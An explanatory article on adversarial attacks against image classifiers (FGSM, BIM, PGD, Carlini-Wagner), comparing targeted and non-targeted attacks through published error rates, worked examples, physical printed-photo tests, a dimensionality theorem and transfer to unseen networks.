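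BIM is still a standard attack, usually used alongside PGD, which adds a random starting point. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) tests a detector against FGSM, BIM and PGD at ε = 8/255. BIM and PGD take steps of ε/4, or two 8-bit levels, which the paper describes as standard practice. Many newer attacks modify BIM's loop. One of them, listed in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, averages the gradient at the current image with the gradient at a point slightly further ahead.

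### Error rates on an undefended network

The main test used Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that gets about 78% of clean validation images right. Kurakin and colleagues attacked 1,000 randomly chosen images at ε = 16, and the network misclassified 65% of the FGSM images, 78% of the BIM images and nearly 100% of the iterative least-likely-class images. The three attacks ranked in the same order on three other networks: a second copy of Inception v3, a version with a different activation function, and Inception v4.

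They also measured accuracy on all 50,000 validation images, at several budgets and with the one-step targeted method included. Subtracting those accuracies from 100% gives these error rates:

| Attack | Goal | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Non-targeted | 59.3% | 61.0% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| One-step least-likely-class | Targeted | 69.2% | 72.8% | 72.8% | 70.5% |
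| BIM | Non-targeted | 68.6% | 71.9% | 73.6% | 74.1% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | Targeted | 76.7% | 94.5% | 98.2% | 99.3% |

The FGSM row comes from a less-trained copy of the network, which misclassified 23% of clean images instead of 22%. If anything, this should make FGSM look a little stronger.

These error rates include images that the network misclassified before the attack. Among images it had classified correctly, the attacks at ε = 16 fooled it on at least 52% (FGSM), 62% (one-step least-likely-class), 67% (BIM) and 99% (iterative least-likely-class). Iterating added about 15 percentage points for the non-targeted attack and 37 for the targeted one.

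All of these figures count any wrong label as an error, even for the two targeted methods, so they do not measure how often the network chose the least likely class. Liu and colleagues did measure how often attacks produced the target label, using 100 images, each with a hand-picked, unrelated target. On each of five networks, their one-step targeted attack succeeded on about 1% of images and their iterative attack on 100%. Su and colleagues later found similarly low rates for targeted FGSM. Most of the wrong labels that the one-step least-likely-class method caused on Inception v3 were therefore probably not the target class. Its images are useful as non-targeted attacks, but they would rarely produce the specific label an attacker wanted.

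BIM's extra steps raised the top-5 error rate more than the top-1 error rate. A top-5 error occurs when the true class is not among the network's five highest-ranked classes. The top-5 error rates on the 1,000 images were 46% for FGSM, 76% for BIM and 94% for the iterative least-likely-class method. BIM's top-5 error rate was almost the same as its top-1 rate of 78%, so when BIM fooled the network, it usually pushed the true class out of the top five as well.

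Larger budgets did not help the non-targeted attacks much either. In Kurakin and colleagues' July experiments, accuracy under FGSM stayed roughly level up to ε = 32, then fell slowly to almost zero at ε = 128. At that size the noise also made the images unrecognisable to people, so the network's errors are not very informative. BIM beat FGSM below about ε = 48 but did not improve at larger budgets.

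### Why the targeted attack caused more errors

The iterative least-likely-class method surprisingly caused more errors than BIM. An ideal non-targeted attack would never do worse than a targeted one under the same perturbation limit, but BIM only takes 20 steps up the cross-entropy loss, and it missed many of the adversarial images that the targeted method found within that limit.

An image with two pixels is enough to reproduce the effect. Suppose both pixel values are 0.5, the L∞ budget is 0.1, and a classifier has three classes with these logits:

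$$z_A = 1, \qquad z_B = -x_1 + 2x_2 + 0.3, \qquad z_C = 3x_1 + 2x_2 - 2.3$$

The true class is A. On the clean image the logits are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, so the classifier is right. Softmax gives probabilities of about 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20.

FGSM raises the loss for A. Since the logit of A is constant, the only way to do this is to raise B and C, and the gradient weights each by its probability:

$$\nabla_x J(x,A) = 0.36\,(-1,\,2) + 0.20\,(3,\,2) \approx (0.23,\; 1.12)$$

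B and C agree that the second pixel should be brighter, but disagree about the first. B is more probable, but C depends three times as strongly on the first pixel, so C prevails. FGSM brightens both pixels and fails. An attack aimed at B darkens the first pixel instead, and succeeds:

| Image | Pixel values | A | B | C | Loss for A | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.82 | A |
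| FGSM | (0.6, 0.6) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.97 | A |
| One step toward B | (0.4, 0.6) | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.92 | B |

FGSM reached the corner with the highest loss within the budget, higher than the loss of the image that fools the classifier. This can happen because cross-entropy rises when several wrong classes each gain a little probability, while the predicted class changes only when one of them overtakes the true class.

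BIM ends at the same corner because the gradient's signs are the same everywhere within the budget, so a random starting point would not help either. A non-targeted attack that reduced the margin instead of raising cross-entropy would succeed in one step, since B is the highest wrong class and the only wrong class that would affect the margin. The failure therefore comes from the loss, not from the non-targeted goal.

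The choice of target also matters. C is the least likely class, and its logit cannot exceed 0.7 within the budget, so no attack can make the classifier predict it. A step toward C ends at (0.6, 0.6), where FGSM also failed. The example shows that targeting one class can find an error that cross-entropy misses, but it doesn't show that the least likely class is a good target.

Because these logits are linear, their slope never changes and extra steps don't help, so the example isolates the effect of the choice of goal. Trying every wrong class in turn never missed an error in Gowal and colleagues' linear examples, but it isn't guaranteed to find every error in deep networks. They could construct cases where an ordinary non-targeted search does better.

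### What may have held BIM back

The two-pixel example shows that such a reversal is possible, but not why it happened on Inception v3. The cause may be a form of gradient masking in which the network assigns the true class a probability so close to 1 that the gradient of the loss for that class rounds to zero. The loss for any other class is then large, so a targeted step still has a usable gradient.

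Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, found this problem in many networks with ordinary training. One of them, a classifier for TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet), had 19.8% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 4/255. Retrying the failed attacks with the second most likely class as the target lowered accuracy to 3.4%. Under PGD, the same change lowered accuracy only from 2.0% to 0.4%, so the problem affected the single-step attack far more than the iterative one. They also found that the second most likely class generally worked better as a target than a random class or the least likely class.

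Inception v3's default training also counts against this explanation. It uses label smoothing, which takes some of the weight off the correct label and spreads it evenly over all the classes. Training this way does little to push the true class's probability all the way to 1, so the loss should rarely get close to zero.

Label smoothing could itself have made BIM less effective. In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network with nine-tenths of the label spread over all the classes and attacked it at ε = 8/255. It kept 74.8% accuracy under a 20-step non-targeted PGD attack, while the same kind of network without smoothing had 0% under PGD. An attack that aimed at different classes in turn cut the smoothed network's accuracy to 25.0%. This resembles the 2016 result, but the smoothing was extreme, and it gave little protection when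 less than about three-tenths of the label was spread. A non-targeted attack with better starting points cut accuracy to 0.15%, so even on this network targeting was not the most effective attack.

A later experiment suggests that BIM can exceed the 78% reported in 2016. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao et al., 2017) tested attacks on Inception v3 at ε = 16, using 1,000 images that the network classified correctly. FGSM fooled it on 72.3% of them, and a ten-step, non-targeted iterative version of FGSM fooled it on all of them. The iterative attack also came close to 100% with the 2016 step size of 1. Because this test left out images that the network already got wrong, its results should be compared with the 67% calculated above for BIM, which makes the discrepancy larger. The cause is unclear, but the most likely explanation is that BIM, as run in 2016, missed many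 errors, and that the least likely class is not an inherently stronger target.

Other networks also produce the opposite order. *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* (2021) notes that researchers disagree about whether targeted or non-targeted attacks are stronger, and compares them on a CIFAR-10 network with 84.3% clean accuracy. Non-targeted PGD reduced accuracy to 10.9%, compared with 44.9% for targeted PGD. The test used average-case targets, so it does not directly contradict a result for the least likely class, but it shows that the 2016 ranking is not a general rule.

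### Printed photographs

The attacks so far assume that the attacker can give the classifier a digital file directly. A robot or a phone gets its images from a camera, which alters every pixel. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adversarial images still worked after being printed and photographed. They used FGSM, BIM and the iterative least-likely-class method, with perturbation budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16.

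The researchers printed pairs of clean and adversarial images on an office printer, several pairs to a sheet, with QR codes in the corners. They then photographed each sheet with a phone, under normal indoor lighting and roughly straight on, but without carefully controlling the distance or angle. Software used the QR codes to straighten the photograph and cut out the images, which Inception v3 then classified. If the software could not find all four codes, the researchers discarded the photograph.

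For each method and budget, the researchers ran one test on 102 random images and another on 102 images chosen to favour the attacker. In the second test, the network had classified every clean image correctly and misclassified its adversarial file with at least 80% confidence. They also calculated a destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that the network classified correctly after they were photographed.

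The results at ε = 16 were as follows. The accuracy figures are for random images.

| Attack | Accuracy on adversarial files | Accuracy on their photographs | Destruction rate, random images | Destruction rate, selected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| BIM | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

Printing and photographing the images reversed the ranking of the attacks, and FGSM went from weakest to strongest. The iterative least-likely-class method had fooled the network on almost every digital file, but the network correctly classified 60% of the photographs of its adversarial images, not far below the 71% for photographs of the matching clean images. At ε = 4, this attack had almost no effect in photographs, with accuracy of 75.8% on adversarial images and 76.8% on clean ones.

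FGSM's advantage over BIM is less certain. Each method had its own random sample of about 100 images, so a difference of several points could easily be chance. At ε = 8 the network correctly classified 49.0% of FGSM photographs and 51.0% of BIM photographs, and at ε = 4 BIM did slightly better than FGSM. FGSM had the lower destruction rate at every budget, but that measure covers only the images each attack had already fooled. Because FGSM fools fewer images, the ones it fools may be harder to classify anyway. The results for the selected images support this, since at ε = 16 the network correctly classified only 82% of the clean photographs in the FGSM set, compared with 93% in the BIM set and 96% in the least-likely-class set.

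According to Kurakin and colleagues, FGSM is more durable because it shifts nearly every pixel value by the full budget. The iterative methods make finer changes that depend on exact pixel values, and printing and photographing blur those changes. Consistent with this explanation, when the researchers selected only images that fooled the network with high confidence, FGSM images survived more often, but images from both iterative attacks survived less often. They suggest that iterative attacks often reach high confidence through delicate combinations of changes that the camera destroys.

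Their tests with simulated distortions support the same conclusion. They applied one distortion at a time to adversarial versions of 1,000 images at ε = 16. Changing the brightness or contrast, which preserves fine patterns, restored the correct label for fewer than 5% of FGSM and BIM images and fewer than 20% of least-likely-class images. Blur, noise and JPEG compression, which damage fine detail, restored it for as many as 80 to 90% of images from the iterative methods.

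The experiment covers only mild conditions. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that such printed images seem to work when they are directly in front of the camera, with small variations in lighting, distance and angle. The experiment also tested attacks that ignored the camera. An attacker who can account for the camera can make use of the extra steps of an iterative attack.

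Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, repeated the experiment with such an attacker. They used six photographs, a ResNet-50 classifier, a colour laser printer and a phone, and compared non-targeted FGSM with a 12-step PGD attack. The classifier recognised five of the six clean photographs when they were printed. When the attacks did not account for the camera, FGSM and PGD were about equally effective after printing. At ε = 16, for example, the classifier recognised two of the six images under each attack.

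In the second version, the researchers printed and photographed the current image before computing each gradient, and they computed the loss on the photograph. The attack could not differentiate through the printer and camera, so it calculated the gradient with respect to the photograph's pixels and applied it to the file. This works because a brighter pixel in the file generally produces a brighter pixel in the photograph, and both attacks use only the gradient's sign.

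PGD then reduced accuracy on the photographs to zero at ε = 4, while FGSM needed ε = 16. Six images are too few for precise rates, but the result suggests that the iterative attacks of 2016 failed when printed largely because they were tuned to the digital file. Each extra step required another sheet of paper and another photograph, and the whole experiment took 113 printouts.

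## From 2016: how much harder it is to force a chosen class

Measuring how far an image is from a chosen class requires an attack that searches for the smallest change and almost never fails. Carlini and Wagner published one in August 2016 and used it to compare easy targets with hard ones.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

The attack is targeted and iterative. Like the L-BFGS attack of 2013, it minimises a weighted sum of the size of the change and a loss for the target class t. The main difference is that it computes the loss from the logits:

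$$\min_{x' \in [0,1]^d} \; \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\Big\{\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big\}$$

With κ = 0, the loss is how far the target's logit is below the highest other logit. For a cat photograph with logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck, the loss for the target "truck" starts at 2. While truck has the highest logit, the loss is zero, and the attack only tries to make the change to the image smaller. Cross-entropy would keep falling as truck's probability rose, long after the label had changed.

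Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on MNIST. Cross-entropy always reached the target but needed about 25% more distortion than the logit loss. Three losses built directly on the probabilities did far worse, reaching the hardest target in only 17% to 24% of cases. When the target's probability is almost zero, changing the pixels barely changes it, so the loss's weight, c, has to be enormous for the attack to make progress. Near the boundary the probability rises steeply, and with the same c the loss then overwhelms the distance term. Carlini and Wagner give this explanation for cross-entropy too, but it fits less well, because the gradient of cross-entropy is strongest when the target's probability is close to zero.

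A change of variables keeps the pixel values valid. The attack searches over a new variable w, which can take any value, and computes each pixel value from it:

$$x'_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big)$$

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every pixel value lies between 0 and 1. The attack can therefore use Adam without clipping after each step, which could disrupt the optimiser because it carries information from one step to the next. In the tests, however, clipping after each step gave almost the same distances with the logit loss.

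The constant c multiplies the loss here, whereas in the L-BFGS formula it multiplies the distance. The attacker therefore uses binary search to find the smallest c that works. In the comparison of losses, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 gradients for one image and one target. Far fewer steps are usually enough, because Adam mostly came within 5% of its best result in 1,000 steps.

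The confidence parameter, κ, sets how far the target class's logit must exceed the largest other logit before the loss stops falling. A larger κ changes the image more and makes the misclassification more confident, which helps when the image must also fool a network the attacker cannot inspect.

The L2 attack also has L∞ and L0 versions. The L∞ version penalises every pixel change above a threshold and lowers the threshold by a tenth each time it succeeds. Penalising only the largest change works badly because the search keeps shrinking one pixel's change while another's grows. The L0 version minimises the number of changed pixels. It runs the L2 attack, freezes the pixel that contributed least, and repeats until the attack fails.

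Carlini and Wagner designed their attack to test defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. A developer trains the network with its logits divided by a constant such as 100, and the network learns logits about 100 times larger to compensate. When the developer removes the division after training, softmax rounds the wrong classes' probabilities to zero and most gradients vanish, which is mostly why the defence had worked. The new attack bypasses softmax by computing its loss on the logits, and it reached every target on the distilled networks. Distillation raised the attack's average L2 change for a random target from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10.

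### Easiest, average and hardest targets

A targeted attack needs a target, and Carlini and Wagner defined three ways to choose one. The average case picks a wrong class at random. The best case attacks every wrong class and keeps the easiest, and the worst case keeps the hardest. If d_t is the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier answer t, the three distances are

$$d_{\text{best}} = \min_{t \neq y} d_t, \qquad d_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{t \neq y} d_t, \qquad d_{\text{worst}} = \max_{t \neq y} d_t$$

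The best case amounts to a non-targeted attack, because the nearest misclassification is the nearest one across all possible target classes. The ratio of the average or worst case to the best case therefore measures how much harder it is to force a chosen class.

The attack reached its target every time in the following tests. The figures are average distances, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.

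| Data | Norm | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | L2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| MNIST | L∞ | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| ImageNet | L∞ | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |

Under L2, a random target class required a perturbation 1.3 times as large as the easiest one on MNIST, 1.9 times on CIFAR-10 and 3 times on ImageNet. For the hardest target, the ratios were 1.9, 3 and 7. The ratios were smaller under L∞, at most 2.5, and much larger under L0, which counts the pixels changed. On ImageNet, the L0 attack changed 48 pixels for the easiest target, 410 for a random one and 5,200 for the hardest, out of about 89,000.

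Two details of the experiment affect these ratios. The CIFAR-10 network misclassified about a fifth of the clean images, and in the best case those images need no change. Leaving them out would raise the best-case average to about 0.21 and make targeting look less difficult by comparison. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner tried only 100 random targets per image instead of all 999. The easiest class probably needs a smaller change than the table suggests and the hardest a larger one, so the true ImageNet ratios are probably larger.

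The gap between the easiest target class and a random one is larger on ImageNet partly because it has so many classes. With 999 wrong classes, one is likely to be very close to the original image, which makes the best case easier without making a random class any easier to reach.

Carlini and Wagner also ran sign attacks, searching for the smallest ε that worked and counting an attack as a failure only if no ε worked. On ImageNet, FGSM caused a misclassification on every image but reached a random target on only 2% of images and the hardest target on none. The iterative version reached a random target on 99% and the hardest on 98%, with average budgets of 0.01 and 0.03. Small budgets therefore don't fully explain FGSM's low targeted success rates. On these networks, a single step in the direction of the first gradient hardly ever passes through the chosen class, however long the step.

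Trying every target class and keeping the smallest change can also find smaller changes than an attack designed to be non-targeted. Changes made by DeepFool, a non-targeted attack, were about 1.6 times as large as those changes on MNIST, 5 times as large on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 times as large on ImageNet. However, DeepFool is much faster, and the two attacks differ in more than their choice of target.

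### Near classes and far ones

Similar classes tend to be close together. *Scratch that! An Evolution-based Adversarial Attack against Neural Networks* (2019) tested an attack that uses only the network's outputs, and measured difficulty by the number of queries. In 500 attacks on CIFAR-10 images, cars and trucks were the hardest images to attack overall, yet turning either one into the other took relatively few queries. Switching between cats and dogs, or between birds and planes, also took relatively few.

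ImageNet has more extreme pairs of classes. *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) looked for a single change that would move a whole class of photographs to another class and survive small transformations of the image. An ordinary universal perturbation turned toy poodles into Maltese dogs 42.4% of the time but never turned perfume into a padlock. A version trained to withstand the transformations succeeded 99.8% of the time on the first pair and 76.4% on the second. The gap between the pairs is large for both methods, though two pairs are too few to establish a rule.

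If similar classes are close together, a non-targeted attack will often end in a class similar to the original. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, examined 289,244 cases in which an adversarial image made on one network fooled another. In 71% of them, the wrong label was among the fooled network's top five classes for the clean photograph. When the original image showed a dog or other canine, the fooled network labelled it as a different canine 84.6% of the time. Canines make up 130 of the 1,000 classes, so a wrong label drawn at random would be a canine about 13% of the time. Bird images were labelled as a different bird 71.4% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

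Ozbulak and colleagues stopped each attack as soon as it succeeded, which favours nearby classes, and a longer attack might have pushed some images into more distant ones. Even so, a careless person might make many of these errors. In a non-targeted success rate, confusing two terriers counts as much as confusing a stop sign with a speed limit sign.

### Which kind of attack is "stronger"

Carlini and Wagner call non-targeted attacks "strictly less powerful" than targeted ones, but the organisers of the 2017 contest describe targeted attacks as "much weaker" in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*. *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* presents this as a conflict, tests it, and agrees with the contest organisers.

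Carlini and Wagner's statement is about what an attacker can achieve, and the contest organisers' is about how often attacks met their goals. An attacker who can produce any chosen label can also produce an error, while one who can only produce errors may have no control over which. In the contest, the best non-targeted entry scored 0.78 out of 1 against defences its makers had not seen, and the best targeted entry scored 0.40. These scores are compatible with Carlini and Wagner's claim, because attacks naturally succeed less often when the goal is harder.

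According to the contest report, every targeted entry also had a worst-case score of zero. The organisers computed worst-case scores over defences, so a zero means that at least one defence stopped the attack completely, whatever the target. *Target Training* instead interprets these zeros as results for worst-case targets.

The experiment in *Target Training* has a more serious problem. Its targeted Carlini-Wagner attack left a CIFAR-10 network with 84.0% accuracy, compared with 84.3% on clean images, while the non-targeted version cut accuracy to 8.5%. In Carlini and Wagner's own tests, the attack reached every random target on a CIFAR-10 network, which would leave accuracy close to zero. With κ = 40, the targeted attack in *Target Training* raised accuracy to 85.7%. It therefore corrected more mistakes than it caused, which suggests that it was probably not aimed at the right classes.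 The result is more likely to reflect a fault in the set-up than a weakness of targeted attacks.

For a defender, non-targeted attacks are the harder case. A network that resists every non-targeted attack within a budget also resists every targeted one, but a network that never classifies a cat as a truck may still classify it as a dog. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says that forcing a chosen class is harder for an attacker and a more meaningful measure of an attack, while showing robustness to non-targeted attacks is harder for a defender.

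*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) proposes a way of training robust networks but reports only targeted accuracy on ImageNet, on the grounds that confusing two similar dog breeds means little. That is a fair reason to care less about some errors, but targeted accuracy also leaves out many serious ones, because a network can avoid one randomly chosen wrong class and still make a dangerous mistake among the other 998. Counting only errors that fall outside the group of similar classes would exclude trivial errors more directly, and Ozbulak and colleagues argue for using ImageNet's class hierarchy in this way.

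Part of the confusion comes from attacks that aim at one class but count any error as a success. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) explain that the target in a smallest-change attack only guides the search, and any resulting misclassification counts. The goal of such an attack is non-targeted even though its loss is targeted. These attacks can test robustness very well. When Croce and Hein compared targeted and non-targeted searches in this sense, the targeted search found an equal or lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 cases for one attack and 29 of 32 for another. Some of this advantage may come from extra attempts, however, because the targeted searches had nine targets and the non-targeted ones had five random starts.

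### The price of a chosen class at higher resolution

ImageNet differs from MNIST and CIFAR-10 in both image size and number of classes, so Carlini and Wagner's figures cannot separate the effects of the two. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) varied only the size, shrinking three sets of high-resolution pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. VegSeed shows 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and Food-30 shows 30 kinds of food. ResynthDB contains pictures from ten AI image generators, and the task is to name the generator.

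For each set and size, they trained four types of network, each in four ways: normally, with adversarial training, and with the image first cleaned up by either JPEG compression or denoising. This gave 192 networks. They attacked them using PGD, with a limit on the change too high to constrain the attack, and stopped at the first success to keep the change to each image small. They then measured the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per pixel value, needed to fool the network on 90% of images.

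For non-targeted attacks on the most robust network at each size, this MSE fell by a factor of about 6 on Food-30, 15 on VegSeed and more than 20 on ResynthDB as the image side grew from 64 to 400 pixels. Larger images were therefore easier to attack in terms of change per pixel, which is what matters for visibility. But the number of pixels grew by a factor of 39, so the total L2 distance rose on all three datasets, from about 2.9 to 4.6 on VegSeed.

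MSE is a squared quantity, so the square root of an MSE ratio gives the ratio of L2 distances. On that scale, a targeted attack needed the following multiples of the non-targeted distance:

| Data | Target | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | Average | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| VegSeed | Hardest | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Food-30 | Average | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Food-30 | Hardest | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
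| ResynthDB | Average | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| ResynthDB | Hardest | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

With 10 to 30 classes, forcing an average class required 1.5 to 2 times the distance needed to cause any error, and the hardest class required at most about 2.5 times. The ratio fell as resolution increased on VegSeed and Food-30, but on ResynthDB it fell and then returned to its starting value.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute the rise on ResynthDB to numerical fluctuation, since the changes there are tiny. Another possible cause is that they compared the most robust network at each image size, and on ResynthDB the 400-pixel network differed from the 256-pixel one in both type and defence. They also tuned the step size for the non-targeted attacks but kept it fixed for the targeted ones, which may have somewhat exaggerated how much harder targeted attacks are. For an average target,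 the absolute gap in MSE between targeted and non-targeted attacks shrank with every increase in size, but it would have done so even at a constant ratio, because both MSEs were falling.

### A theorem about very large images

Most theoretical explanations of adversarial images cover only non-targeted attacks. Many rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in a high-dimensional space almost every point lies close to any set that fills at least half the space. The area outside any one class's region usually fills more than half the space, so almost every image is close to one that the classifier gets wrong. Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, objected that this cannot explain targeted attacks, because an image near the edge of its region probably has only one other region next to it.

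Shamir and colleagues offered a different argument, based on the number of pixels changed. Inside each of its linear regions, a network with m classes computes m scores that are linear in the pixels, so adjusting about m pixel values is generally enough to move all the scores as desired. The attack takes many small steps towards the scores of an image from the target class and reuses the same pixels each time, so the number of changed pixels stays near m. On MNIST, they could turn a digit into any other by changing the same 11 pixels. The argument allows pixels darker than black or brighter than white, which real images cannot contain. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, which keeps pixels within the valid range, needed to change 16 pixels on average and 33 for the hardest target.

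Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the concentration argument to chosen classes. Their theorem treats an image as a point in a cube with n dimensions, one per pixel value, and makes two assumptions. The classifier must assign every class at least a share V₀ of the cube's volume, and V₀ must not shrink as n grows. The images of the original class must also be spread out, so that their probability density never exceeds some number U. Then, for any MSE γ, an image of that class can reach the target class with probability at least

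$$1 - U e^{-\pi n \gamma}$$

by a change whose MSE is at most

$$\gamma\left(1 + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V_0)}{\pi n \gamma}}\right)^2$$

The proof expands the target's region in two stages. The first adds every point within a distance ε₀ of it, where ε₀ is slightly more than √(ln(1/V₀)/π). The enlarged region must fill at least half the cube. Otherwise, the points outside it would fill more than half, and nearly the whole cube would lie within ε₀ of them, leaving less than V₀ for the target's original region. The second stage expands the enlarged region by a further ε = √(nγ), and by concentration of measure the result covers almost the whole cube. A non-targeted attack needs only the second stage, so forcing a chosen class adds ε₀ to the distance. This extra distance does not depend on n, while ε grows with the square root of n if γ stays fixed, so the ratio of ε₀ to ε goes to zero as n goes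 to infinity.

The bound is loose at ordinary image sizes. A 224-by-224 colour image has n = 150,528. With 1,000 classes, the smallest region can fill at most a thousandth of the cube, so the bound is tightest at V₀ = 0.001. Even then, for a non-targeted MSE of γ = 10⁻⁵, the bound allows a targeted MSE 11.7 times as large, or 3.4 times the L2 distance. The factor of 2 in the formula is larger than the proof requires, but removing it still allows a targeted MSE 4.9 times as large. The image would need to be about 11,000 pixels on each side for the stated bound to be within 10% of γ.

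The assumption about density fails. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how much of the cube each image class occupies by fitting a box around its images, and found that the volume shrinks at least exponentially as n grows. For an average VegSeed class at 64 by 64 pixels, it was about e^(−1.82n). The density inside such a small box is so high that the theorem guarantees nothing unless the MSE exceeds about 0.58, on a scale where turning a black image white gives 1. The measured attacks needed less than a hundredth of that. The boxes may be too small, because the estimates come from altered copies of a few hundred originals per class, but the assumption fails by a very wide margin.

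This finding also weakens the case for the other assumption. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that an accurate classifier must give every class a reasonable share of the cube. But if real images occupy almost none of the cube, a classifier can label them all correctly and still assign nearly the whole cube, mostly images that look like noise, to one or two classes.

The VegSeed results support the same conclusion. If the 15 classes had equal shares of the cube, the bound at 64 by 64 pixels would be 2.7 times the non-targeted MSE. The attacks needed 3.8 times the non-targeted MSE for an average class and 6.3 times for the hardest. Imperfect searches could explain some of the excess, but the theorem does not predict the measured increase. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect of image size comes from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, the distribution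 of real images or the design of neural networks.

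## From 2016: attacks carried over to an unseen model

Most of the attacks described so far need the classifier's gradients. An attacker who cannot compute them can rely on transfer from a surrogate model, but an attack that almost always fools the surrogate may do badly on another network. In November 2016, Kurakin and colleagues concluded that single-step attacks were "the best for mounting black-box attacks". But later work showed that iterative attacks transfer much better than single-step ones if they are kept from overfitting the surrogate. It is still harder to make an unseen model predict a chosen label than to make it misclassify the image.

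### The 2016 ranking

Kurakin and colleagues tested transfer on the same four ImageNet networks on which they had measured error rates. Two were copies of Inception v3 that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. The researchers used one network to make adversarial versions of 1,000 randomly chosen images, then tested them on another.

To calculate the transfer rate, they kept only the images that the surrogate classified correctly when clean and misclassified after the attack, then counted how many of these the second network also misclassified. They also reported the second network's error rate on all 1,000 images, without this filter. The results from one copy of Inception v3 to the other at ε = 16 were:

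| Attack | Transfer rate | Error rate, all images | Top-5 error rate, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56% | 52% | 28% |
| BIM | 46% | 51% | 17% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 13% | 32% | 12% |

FGSM's lead over BIM nearly disappears in the second column because FGSM fools the surrogate less often. Out of every 100 images, roughly 43 FGSM images, 56 BIM images and 78 least-likely-class images would have passed the filter. Multiplying by the transfer rates gives about 24, 26 and 10 images that fooled both networks. FGSM's higher transfer rate applies to a smaller group of images, which are probably easier to attack. The transfer rate matters to an attacker who can test images on the surrogate and discard the failures, but the two methods were about equal for an attacker who has to alter every image.

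However, FGSM still caused clearly more top-5 errors on the second network. BIM had been much better at pushing the true class out of the top five on the surrogate, but none of that advantage carried over.

The least-likely-class method did worst on every measure. An ordinary Inception v3 misclassifies about 22% of clean images, so the attack added only about 10 percentage points to the error rate. As before, any error counted as a success for this targeted attack, whether or not the network predicted the target class. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) instead reports two rates: an untargeted transfer rate, which is the share of images fooling the surrogate that also fool the second network, and a targeted transfer rate, which is the share of images reaching the target class on the surrogate that also reach it on the second network. The 13% is an untargeted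 transfer rate.

Liu and colleagues also found little difference between single-step and iterative attacks that month. They tested non-targeted attacks on every pairing of five networks. Images from a 100-step attack fooled the unseen network 80% of the time on average over the 20 pairs, and images from a single step proportional to the gradient fooled it 82% of the time. These rates are much higher than Kurakin and colleagues' because the changes were larger. Their root mean square was about 23 of the 255 brightness levels, while a budget of ε = 16 allows at most 16. When Liu and colleagues kept the iterative attack's changes below 2 levels, its images still fooled the surrogate but transferred poorly.

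### Overfitting to the surrogate

Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the surrogate's parameters. In training, a model overfits when it learns accidental details of its training data and then does badly on new data. A year later, Dong and colleagues extended the comparison by likening the adversarial image to the model being trained, the surrogate to the training data, and transfer to performance on new data.

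They tested this by running BIM on Inception v3 for 1 to 10 steps. As the number of steps rose, its success rate on three other networks gradually fell, even though it almost always fooled Inception v3.

Liu and colleagues had already mapped what such overfitting might look like. They shifted a photograph of an anemone fish along two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random direction, and recorded the label that each of five networks gave at every point. The gradients of different networks were nearly perpendicular, but the outer boundaries of the region labelled "anemone fish" lined up well. An image pushed over one network's boundary has therefore often crossed the others too.

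VGG-16 also had a small hole inside this region, where an adversarial image fooled it but not the other networks. Dong and colleagues argue that BIM easily gets stuck in such holes because it follows the surrogate's gradient at every step. The map covers only one photograph, so it doesn't show how common the holes are.

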